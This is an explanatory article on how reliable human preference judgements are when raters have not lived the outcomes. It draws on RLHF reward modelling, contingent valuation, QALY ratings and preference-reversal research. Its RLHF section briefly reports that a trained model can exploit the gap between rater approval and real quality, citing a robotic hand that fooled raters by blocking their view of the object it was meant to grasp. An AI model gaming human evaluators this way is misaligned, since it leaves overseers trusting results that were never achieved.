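# The reliability of human preference judgements about outcomes raters cannot experience

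## What it means to judge an outcome one cannot experience

In a preference judgement, a person called a rater decides which of two outcomes is better. Health economists collect such judgements to help decide which treatments to fund, and AI companies collect them to train chatbots. The rater has often lived through neither outcome, as when a healthy adult compares two illnesses or a survey respondent weighs the lives of people who will be born in three hundred years. An unexperienced outcome is one that the rater has not lived through when judging it and may never be able to. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long asked how far anyone should rely on judgements about such outcomes, and AI developers now face the same question.

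AI developers pay raters to choose the better of two AI responses. For example, a user might write that she has an offer of a better-paid job in a city four hours away, that her 78-year-old father lives down the road, and that she must reply by Friday. One response recommends taking the job and sets out a budget and a visiting schedule. The other recommends first asking the employer for six months of remote work. The rater chooses one, but which advice is better depends on things that have not happened yet: how the employer takes the request, how the father's health holds up, and whether she likes the work. The result of her decision is a long-horizon outcome, meaning one that arrives long after the judgement (anything from weeks to centuries). Even a year later, when the user knows how her choice turned out, nobody will know how the other one would have turned out.

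### Why the experience is missing

A rater may be unable to experience an outcome because it happens to someone else. A rater judging whether someone should move four hours away from their father, for example, will not have to move or make the drive. The same holds for a parent judging what kind of life a newborn will have, or a healthy person judging an illness. In many of these cases, someone else has had the experience, and a researcher could ask them about it.

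Another reason is that the outcome may not have happened yet. The user herself has not lived through the coming year, so on Friday she is guessing too. She can find out by waiting a year, but no rater alive when the question comes up can wait a century.

The hardest case is an outcome that would change the person judging it. Having a child or losing one's hearing, for example, can change what a person cares about. Waiting until afterwards to ask does not help much, because the person's earlier and later judgements may disagree even if both are sincere. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point to philosophical work on preferences that change over time and treat this drift as a difficulty for fitting a fixed score to human choices.

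More than one of these reasons can apply at once. If moving to the city would make the user more ambitious and less patient, the rater is judging someone else's future, and the version of the user who would live it does not exist yet.

### Perspective

Perspective here means the standpoint from which a rater judges an outcome. It has three parts: whose life is at stake, at what time, and whether the rater looks at the outcome from inside or outside.

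The job example leaves all three parts of the perspective unspecified. A rater can ask what she would want in the user's place, what would suit this particular user, or what would be best for the father. She can judge as of Friday, when a missed chance looks large, or as of a year later, when the new salary has become ordinary. She can imagine living the outcome (the Tuesday evenings in a new flat, the phone calls home) or assess it from outside, as a career adviser might, by its pay and promotion prospects. Even with only two options for each part, she could judge a single pair of responses from eight perspectives. She could prefer the job from outside and the remote trial from inside while believing the same facts.

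Whoever writes the rater's instructions can settle some of this or leave it open. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that choosing the instructions adds another layer of arbitrary choice, and that they knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions affects the results.

### What a judgement can get right or wrong

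Reliability means giving the same answer under equivalent conditions, and validity means that the answer measures what the researcher meant to measure. A rater who is asked which advice is better but always picks the longer response is perfectly reliable, yet her answers have little validity. A preference for long answers is one of the known biases in preference data. Reliability is necessary for validity, because answers that flip at random cannot be valid measures of anything, but it is not sufficient.

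Whether a change in a rater's preference makes her judgement unreliable depends partly on the perspective she takes. Her judgement is unreliable if she prefers the job on Monday and the remote trial on Tuesday when nothing about the question has changed. But if she prefers the job when thinking of herself and the remote trial when thinking of the user, she is judging under different conditions, and the change may be entirely reasonable. Whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose of the question.

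A second distinction is between two kinds of utility that a preference judgement might validly measure. Decision utility is the weight an outcome gets in a choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome is for the person living through it. When a rater chooses between jobs, a higher salary may weigh heavily in her decision but add little to an average day the following spring, while living far from her father may weigh little in the decision but matter more day to day. To judge experienced utility in advance, she needs affective forecasting, the prediction of how someone will feel in a future situation, and she may do it badly.

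A click on the better response records a choice, so at most it reveals decision utility directly. Casper and colleagues trace the method that AI developers use to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that a person's goals can be learned from their behaviour. They also point out that this kind of training substitutes human approval for a true measure of how desirable the result is, and that a model can exploit the difference. Experienced utility is one candidate for that true measure, but there are others. The user may think she owes it to her father to stay close even if the year turns out less pleasant for her, and a rater who respected this would not be making a forecasting mistake.

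### From a click to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for training an AI system on raters' preferences. It starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on written examples of good answers. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater says which is best. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

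Some of the rater's opinion is lost before training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes early work in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. The developers then reduced each mark to a binary signal for training. He adds that the chosen response need not be good, only preferred to the alternative shown. If both pieces of advice about the job are poor, the rater still marks one as preferred.

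The developer next fits a reward model, which predicts which response raters prefer. This is often a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that returns a single score for a prompt and response. Finally, the developer trains the original model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This step normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without it the trained model tends to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. In practice, developers repeat this process several times.

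The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the advice to take the job scores 2 and the advice to ask for remote work scores 1. For a difference of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the model expects about 73 raters in 100 to prefer the advice to take the job. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. A reward model can therefore rank two pieces of advice without containing information on whether either would leave the user well off.

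To fit the model, the developer starts from the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. The usual measure of misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the scores differ by 1 in favour of the job, a rater who picks the job adds 0.31 to the misfit, while a rater who picks the remote trial adds 1.31 and has more influence on the fitted scores.

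All of this assumes that each response to a given prompt has one underlying score, and that variation in raters' answers is noise around that score. This assumption can be tested. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score differences add up to 2, and the formula requires that about 88% prefer A to C. Circular preferences can occur only by chance. The formula also has no term for whose life the rater had in mind, or when.

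In *Lecture 8*, Lambert contrasts this with the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which gives the conditions for representing someone's preferences by a single utility function. The person must be able to compare any two options, and their preferences must be non-circular and satisfy continuity and independence. Lambert holds that essentially none of this is true of the preferences in RLHF, which drift during labelling, depend on framing and reduce many dimensions to one number. This is a strong claim. If it holds, the theorem cannot justify trusting a reward model's score, but the model may still be useful because a rough score can predict most choices.

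Raters' judgements also depend on what they can see. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues (2020) in which people rated flat renderings of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked the same on screen. A better camera angle might have fixed that, but raters of the job advice cannot see any of the year that follows it.

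### Where human labels still count

Human comparisons were once the main source of feedback for training chatbots. Developers now also use AI feedback, in which another model makes the comparisons, and verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a result with a known solution.

Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while a piece of AI feedback costs less than a cent. He describes AI feedback as having become the default, yet reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He cites a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but have low bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise and high bias. The low bias of human data is doubtful when raters have not experienced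 the outcomes. If raters tend to misjudge a year in a new city in the same direction, collecting more of their labels will not reveal the error.

NVIDIA used verifiable rewards in the main stage of reinforcement learning for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with 21 training environments covering areas such as mathematics, code and safety. A software engineering stage followed, and then a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. NVIDIA trained the reward model on existing and newly collected human comparisons. For the successor, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it trained a specialised "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, and the final model learned from this teacher alongside teachers for other skills. The alignment teacher accounted for 20% of the prompts in one round and 30% in the next.

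NVIDIA has also moved away from plain Bradley-Terry reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative reward models, which produce a written judgement, generalise better. NVIDIA still trained its generative reward model to reproduce preference rankings and helpfulness scores, so the training target remained a judgement of the text.

Other developers use no new human labels. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage called RLHF, but its rewards come from an openly available reward model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers working on reasoning and agent tasks with checkable results often skip preference training. Lambert concedes that the exact balance between human and AI preferences is unknown for the latest models.

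So human preference labels probably make up a smaller share of the training signal than they did, and they matter most where there is no answer key. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision in such areas. Advice about the job has no answer key. No program can check it at training time, and an AI judge has not lived through the year either.

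### Three views of what these judgements measure

On the averaging view, a rater's judgement is a noisy measurement of something real. Each rater is somewhat wrong, but their errors go in different directions, so the average of a large enough group will be close to the right answer. The Bradley-Terry model fits this view. A developer who held the averaging view would respond to doubts about the job comparison by hiring more raters.

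The experience view accepts that a judgement about an outcome can be right or wrong, but denies that averaging raters' judgements finds the right answer. On this view, people who have not lived through an outcome make the same mistakes, so averaging does not remove them. The developer should instead ask people who once moved away from an ageing parent, or wait and collect a hindsight rating, which is a judgement given after the outcome is known.

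According to the construction view, raters form an answer when asked, based on whatever the question makes salient, rather than reporting a settled preference. From a different perspective, they would give a different answer that was equally their own. On this view, using more raters or experienced raters would not help until someone had decided which perspective the question was about.

The views differ on facts that researchers can partly check. If judgements barely move when the perspective changes, there is little for the construction view to explain. If they move a long way, it matters whether the movements cancel out across raters or share a direction, whether people with experience of the outcome give steadier judgements than those without, and whether raters who see the outcome come to agree. These measurements would not settle one disagreement. When living through something has changed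 a person's values, supporters of the construction view can argue that the later judgement differs only in coming later, and supporters of the experience view have to show that it is better informed.

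## The case for averaging raters and the case for asking people with experience

Those who favour averaging raters' judgements and those who favour asking people with experience agree that a question such as whether to take a particular job has a right answer, but they disagree about how to find it.

### Preferences reported with error

Economists and psychologists often express the averaging view as a random utility model. The model treats a rater's impression of an outcome as a stable value, v, plus a random error, e, that changes from one occasion to the next:

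impression of A = v(A) + e(A)

The rater chooses A when her impression of A is higher than her impression of B. She rarely picks B if v(A) is far above v(B), because only a large error can reverse her choice, but her choices vary more when the two values are close. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described a version of this model with normally distributed errors in 1927. With independent errors from a slightly different distribution, the Gumbel, the model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

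In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's inconsistency helps show how strong her preference is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a rater who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts. They accept that this can be a measurable weak preference and that training a model on it can be defensible. That rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. If the rater chose A every time, a developer could not tell whether she liked it slightly more or much more.

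However, the error term can represent either a slip, as when a tired rater misreads the budget, or an unrecorded difference in taste, such as how much each rater values living near family. Averaging removes slips, but averaging tastes gives the choice a population would make on balance, which may not be the best outcome for this user.

### What a majority can correct

The argument for adding raters goes back to the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of picking the better advice, and that raters make mistakes independently. With five raters, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are about 20%, 41% and 33%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. With 25 raters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

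Now suppose that all the raters judge the job as of Friday, when a missed chance looks large, and that this shared perspective lowers each rater's chance of being right to 40%. The majority of five raters is then right only 32% of the time. Adding raters makes this worse. With 25 raters, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and with 101, about 2%. A developer could not detect the problem from the ratings, because around 60% of the raters would favour the wrong advice, and the split would look the same if that advice were slightly better.

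Scores behave in a similar way. If each rater's score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then the average of n raters has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a typical error of 20 points. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of 100 raters has a typical error of 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is about 10 points, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 10.

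Averaging can still work when raters share a good deal of error. If half the raters share a perspective that makes them right 80% of the time, and the other half share one that makes them right 40% of the time, a rater drawn at random is right 60% of the time. A majority of five such raters is right 68% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is almost always right. So a developer who favors averaging has reason to recruit raters who think about the question differently, as well as more raters.

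Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random error and averaging recovers the signal. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging and hold stable views on it, and the rating task must record those views without systematic distortion. They think many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better written or more accurate, plausibly meet these conditions. It is less clear whether comparisons of advice about leaving an elderly father meet them.

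### Modelling the errors

A supporter of averaging can answer that the simple calculation treats all raters and questions alike, and that a better statistical model need not. For example, a developer could extend the Bradley-Terry formula like this:

P(rater j prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼ × (r(A) − r(B)) + bⱼ × x)))

Here aⱼ measures how closely rater j's choices follow the underlying scores, x is a feature that should not matter, such as how much longer A is than B, and bⱼ measures how much that feature affects the rater's choices. If the scores differ by 1 and the lengths are equal, a rater with a = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, while a rater with a = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The fitted scores will therefore depend mainly on the first rater's choices. The developer can add a similar parameter for each question to account for questions where everyone's choices are noisy.

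Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions are available, but reply that some answers contain no information about values, because the rater holds no view, while others contain information only as long as the wording stays fixed. A developer should discard the first kind and interpret the second with care, but a single noise term with extra parameters does not clearly separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, in one dataset, less consistent raters tended to judge content as less harmful, so the errors were not symmetrical around a common score.

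A modeller who knows about this asymmetry can include it in the model, but an error that every rater makes is harder to deal with. Suppose the remote trial is better by 0.5, but all raters overrate the job by 1.5 because they can picture a salary more easily than a year of long drives. The job will seem better by 1, and about 73% of them will pick it. They would make the same choices if the job really were better by 1 and nobody were biased. The developer cannot distinguish the two situations by fitting a model to these choices alone, and would need other evidence, such as ratings from people without the bias or a record of how the year went.

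### Surveys about losses nobody witnesses

Environmental economists faced this problem decades before AI developers did. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills. Some of that damage, such as fishermen's lost catch, can be valued at market prices. But people who will never visit a coast may still care that it exists. Economists call this passive-use value, and it can hardly be measured from what people buy or do.

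The main way to measure it is contingent valuation, a survey method in which researchers describe a programme that would prevent some environmental damage and ask people what they would pay for it. NOAA asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the results were reliable enough to use. The panel concluded in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) that good surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, though not the final figure.

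The panel's case depended on careful design as well as large samples. The panel wanted researchers to draw a random sample, interview people in person, and ask them to vote on whether to pay a stated amount. It also wanted interviewers to describe the damage accurately, remind people of similar places that remain unharmed, and allow them not to answer. The panel conceded that wording would still affect the results, but pointed out that wording also affects real referendums, whose results people accept as evidence of what voters want.

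Some of the panel's advice follows the averaging view. The panel calculated that asking 1,000 people a yes-or-no question would keep the sampling error to about 3 percentage points, assuming simple random sampling. It also recommended averaging over separate samples taken at different times, and said that a clear trend over time would cast doubt on the result.

For losses that last for years, the panel proposed that experts estimate how fast the coast would recover and discount future losses to the present. Raters would say only what they would pay to avoid a given amount of damage for a fixed period, such as a year. Raters would then not have to forecast, which removes one source of error in judging long-term outcomes. In the job example, someone who knows about remote work could estimate how likely the employer is to agree, and raters would judge only how good each possible year would be,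 though they would still not have lived it.

The panel did not expect averaging to remove every error. In a study by Duffield and Patterson (1991), one group said whether they would give money to maintain the flow of two Montana rivers, and a comparable group had the chance to give. More people were willing to give when the money was hypothetical. A larger sample would only have measured this overstatement more precisely. To counter it, the panel recommended choosing the more cautious option wherever the survey design left a choice, so that the figures would err on the low side.

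A more serious objection is that people's answers barely change with the size of the loss, which is called insensitivity to scope. The panel described a study by Desvousges and colleagues (1992) on preventing migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. People would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Taken literally, this means that saving another 198,000 birds after the first 2,000 is worth nothing. Kahneman had earlier found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one region.

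Critics concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. If so, the survey's problem is validity rather than reliability. The three bird samples agreed closely with one another, as they should if the survey is reliable, but the survey does not seem to have measured the value of the birds.

The bird study also has a weakness. The researchers told people that 2,000 birds were much less than 1% of the population and that 200,000 were about 2%, so people may have considered both losses small. The panel acknowledged this but still found that the result raised serious questions. It decided that a survey should count as unreliable if its answers vary too little with the size of the loss, and it placed the burden of proof on the survey's designers.

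The panel also thought that people might be better at relative judgements than absolute ones. It suggested that the government assess a few reference spills thoroughly and that later surveys ask whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing one of those. RLHF relies on comparisons for a similar reason. But a comparison helps only if raters notice the difference that matters, and people who value 2,000 and 200,000 birds equally might not notice it.

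### Asking people who know both sides

John Stuart Mill proposed a different test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who has experienced both, or by the majority of them if they disagree. Under this test, people who know only one of the pleasures are not competent judges, however many of them there are.

The restriction is hard to meet. Someone who stayed near her father and someone who moved away each know only one of the two outcomes. Only a person who has done both would qualify, and even she would have done them at different ages and in different circumstances.

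Mill also faced the objection that some people who know both the higher and the lower pleasures settle for the lower. He answered that they had usually lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones. This answer weakens the test, because anyone who dislikes an experienced judge's verdict can claim that the experience has damaged her judgement.

Mill would ask experienced people for a verdict. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman went further and wanted to measure the experience while it was happening. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) revived Jeremy Bentham's idea of utility as pleasure and pain. Economists had largely abandoned this idea in favour of decision utility, because they held that nobody could observe pleasure and pain, and that rational people's choices would reveal all that anyone needed to know about them.

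Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons. To show why choices are not enough, they describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility, even though his experiences of them are very different.

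Their alternative starts with instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, as reported at the time. Under certain assumptions, the total experienced utility of an episode is the area under the curve of instant utility, after a suitable rescaling. These include that adding a neutral period leaves the total unchanged, that improving any moment never lowers the total, and that replacing one part of an episode with a better part always makes the whole better. It follows that an hour of mild discomfort counts the same whenever it occurs, and that two such hours are twice as bad as one.

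People do not remember pain by adding up every moment of it. In one trial of an experiment, participants held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

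The researchers explain this by a peak-end rule, under which people remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst and final moments. Most participants felt their pain ease noticeably during the extra 30 seconds, from a mean of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale. If 8.5 was also their peak, the extra time lowered the peak-end average from 8.5 to about 6.5, even though it added to the total pain. Colonoscopy patients showed the same pattern. Their later ratings correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average of the pain they reported during the procedure, and at only 0.03 with how long it lasted.

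These findings complicate the case for asking people with experience, because someone who has lived through an outcome may still misreport it afterwards. A hindsight rating is therefore not the same as a measurement of experienced utility. However, the experiments covered short, passive episodes that were uniformly pleasant or unpleasant, and the researchers warn that the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. A year in a new city, for example, is long and mixed and has no obvious last moment.

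The case against inexperienced raters is that their prediction errors tend to run in the same direction. *Experienced Utility as a Standard of Policy Evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) describes two such errors. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (the focusing illusion). Kahneman and colleagues add that people often judge a long-lasting state by the change that leads to it. When asked about living with paraplegia, for example, they may think about the day of the accident.

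Kahneman and colleagues limit their method to cases where someone has already decided that experienced utility is the right standard. A more recent paper, *Back to Kahneman*, adds two conditions. The measurement must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and the outcome must be independent of the others it might be combined with. The job fails the second condition if the pleasure of a new flat depends on how her father is doing.

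### Patients or the public

Health economists have debated whether to ask people with experience for longer than AI developers have, and in more detail. Kahneman (2008) saw a close connection between their debate and contingent valuation. Many health services compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they provide, which weight each year of life by the patient's health. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. If a rater thinks 10 years with an illness are as good as 7 years in full health, the illness scores 0.7, and curing it for 10 years gains 3 QALYs. If she thinks those 10 years are only as good as 5 healthy years, the same cure gains 5 QALYs.

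Ratings of an illness can depend on who gives them. In England and Wales, official guidance from 2013 recommended asking the general public to rate illnesses from descriptions, while Swedish guidance from 2017 preferred ratings from people who had the condition. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 publications that argued for one source or the other, and sorted their arguments into 16 themes favouring patients and 19 favouring the public.

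The most common argument for asking patients is that they know what the illness is like, while the public has only a description, which is always incomplete. The same words can also mean different things to the two groups. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) mentions a patient with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to include getting about in a wheelchair. A healthy rater would probably have read the question differently.

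Healthy people may also have too little experience of severe illness to see differences within it. Paralysis of one side of the body seems terrible to them with or without the loss of speech, but being able to speak makes a large difference to a patient. This resembles insensitivity to scope, except that, on this argument, experience would correct it.

Supporters of asking the public argue that patients' ratings have problems too. Patients may have forgotten what full health is like, or may understate their limitations because admitting them is painful. A score can also change meaning if a patient starts comparing her health with that of other patients. Some writers also worry that patients have an interest in exaggerating how bad their condition is to attract funding. Helgesson and colleagues doubt that this happens much, because patients often rate their condition as less bad than the public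 does, which makes a cure look less valuable.

Helgesson and colleagues reject many arguments as irrelevant to accuracy. Taxpayers may deserve a say in how a health service spends their money, for instance, but this does not make them good judges of what an illness is like. Similarly, a company may have good reasons to want a representative sample of the public to shape its chatbot's behaviour, but that does not mean the sample can tell which advice will turn out well.

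The review tentatively concludes that people with experience are the more accurate source, mainly because they are better informed. It says the balance would change if there were evidence that patients are no better informed about their own health. The review acknowledges that one of its authors had previously published a set of experience-based health values.

Their conclusion is plausible but incomplete. A QALY score compares an illness with full health, so a good rater needs to know both. Brazier and colleagues point out that someone who has been ill for many years may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds the illness. They also argue that patients who value their own health by the time trade-off are still not reporting experienced utility in Kahneman's sense, because they must imagine a shorter, healthier life and then death. Patients with recent experience of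 both states would come closest to Mill's competent judges.

People with experience of severe illness may be hard to recruit. In a Swedish survey of about 46,000 people that Brazier and colleagues discuss, only 0.1%, or roughly 46 people, reported the worst level of mobility. Those who are worst affected may be unable or unwilling to take part, which would make severe illness look better than it is.

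People also disagree about what the rating should measure. If a health state consists only of how it feels, nobody else can correct the patient. If it also includes what the patient is able to do, an outsider may notice a loss that the patient does not miss. According to OHE's *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), a summary of Kahneman's lecture by the health economics institute that hosted it, even Kahneman saw reasonable grounds for measuring both patients' and public values and thought no single measure sufficient.

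### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Test | If averaging works | If experience is what matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask from a different perspective | Answers change little, or the changes cancel out across raters | Inexperienced raters' answers shift in a common direction, and experienced raters' answers shift less |
| Add more inexperienced raters | The average approaches what people report while living the outcome | The average settles, but away from those reports |
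| Compare people with and without experience | Both groups have similar averages | The averages differ in a consistent direction |
| Show raters more of the outcome | Answers become less scattered around the same average | The average moves towards the answers of experienced people |
| Change the size or length of the outcome | Average answers change to match | Reports made at the time track the change better than predictions do |

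If patients and the public give different average ratings for the same illness, either at least one group tends to err in one direction or the groups are answering different questions. The difference alone does not show which group is right. A more informative study would follow the same people before, during and after an illness, record how they feel, and compare those records with their earlier predictions and later memories.

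Neither view explains why equally experienced people who agree on the facts would reverse their preference when asked to judge for a parent instead of themselves. A supporter of averaging would have to call the reversal noise, and a supporter of asking people with experience would have to say that these people didn't have enough of it.

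## The case that no settled preference exists until a perspective is chosen

On the construction view, someone who prefers the job for herself and the remote trial for her parent had no settled preference until she knew whose life to think about, so she has not made a mistake. Psychologists who hold this view rely on experiments in which the same people give conflicting answers. Philosophers have a separate argument about experiences that change what a person cares about.

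### Answers without opinions

Some people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and the political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. His 1964 study drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several political issues, a person's answer in one year poorly predicted their answer in another. Answers differed about as much over two years as over four, though gradual changes of mind should have produced a larger difference over four. Converse concluded that on some issues a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random.

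Ghafouri and colleagues apply this work to AI raters. They note that people without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. A rater who has to pick one of two responses doesn't have that option.

Unstable answers do not prove that people lack opinions, however. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey questions caused much of the instability. If people hold stable opinions and the questions measure them with a lot of random error, their answers will differ by as much over two years as over four. This is the averaging view applied to politics, and it fits Converse's pattern equally well.

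A constructed preference draws on things the rater cares about, unlike a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by looking at what she is judging. If she gives a routine greeting wildly different scores on different days, she probably has no view of it. Advice about moving away from an elderly father involves many things she cares about, but she may not have decided in advance how much each one matters. She works that out while answering, and may work it out differently next time.

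The psychologist Paul Slovic did much of the research behind this idea. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

### Two bets, two rankings

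The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on gambling. It included these two bets:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 |

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed pairs of bets like this to 173 male students, who chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. A student with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet he chose.

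Across six pairs of bets, students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people work out the two answers differently. To set a price, a student starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards for the risk, usually by too little. On average, the students asked $3.56 more for the long shots than the bets were worth. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. In a later test of this explanation, reported by Slovic, researchers replaced some cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as expected if people start from the prize money when they set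 a price.

### Could the reversals be noise?

The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was about 3.1 out of 4, whether or not they later put a higher price on the long shot. A supporter of averaging might reply that the students were nearly indifferent between the bets and chose at random, but these ratings are evidence against that.

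An experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) is harder to explain as noise. People chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They also named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in place of each. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

Random errors can shrink a majority towards an even split. They cannot reverse it if each person has one stable ranking, and if errors are less common than correct answers and equally likely whichever payment a person prefers.

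In the betting experiments, people often set a price on the long shot and then took a smaller sum when offered it in place of the bet. This overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Slovic does not accept that this shows choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it, because "overpricing" means only that a price is too high compared with the same person's choices.

Choices also have their own bias. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Judging by their figures, only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who have to choose look for a reason they can defend, such as saving more lives. If this also holds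 for advice, raters who compare two responses will tend to favour whichever does better on the consideration that is easiest to defend, such as the father's age.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the reversals disappear. They listed 13 possible objections to the original experiments and designed their own experiment to address them, but the reversals remained. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tested 14 students who played for real money after long individual instructions. When these students had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment.

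In the 1990s, two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals by having people trade repeatedly in a market, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent about bets. But a rater who compares advice about next year gets no feedback and no penalty for inconsistency.

People do not always want to correct inconsistent preferences. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times. Yet he had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his prices and his choices, he said he was.

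These experiments varied how people answered but not their perspective, since every student judged his own winnings. They support the construction view by showing that an answer can depend on what people attend to while producing it. Changing perspective also changes what people attend to, but the betting experiments cannot show how much this affects answers.

### An experience that changes the person judging it

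The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some preferences would remain unsettled however carefully people thought about them. Her main example is the decision to have a first child. In outline, the argument of Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, is:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
2. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them, so they need to know the value of that experience.
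3. Nobody can know what certain experiences are like without having had them.
4. Having a first child is one of those experiences.
5. A person without children therefore cannot give the outcome even a rough value, and cannot rationally make the decision in the usual way.

For the third premise, Paul uses a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Until then, she cannot tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Paul believes someone without children is in the same position, because pregnancy, birth and caring for a newborn are unlike anything she has been through. Looking after a niece teaches her how to change a nappy but not what it is like to have a child of her own.

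The fifth step also applies to deciding to remain childless, since that too requires a comparison with parenthood. Paul compares the decision to valuing a lottery ticket without knowing the prize. She concludes only that imagining what parenthood will be like is not a good reason to have children. She does not claim that having children is wrong or that nobody can have good reasons for it.

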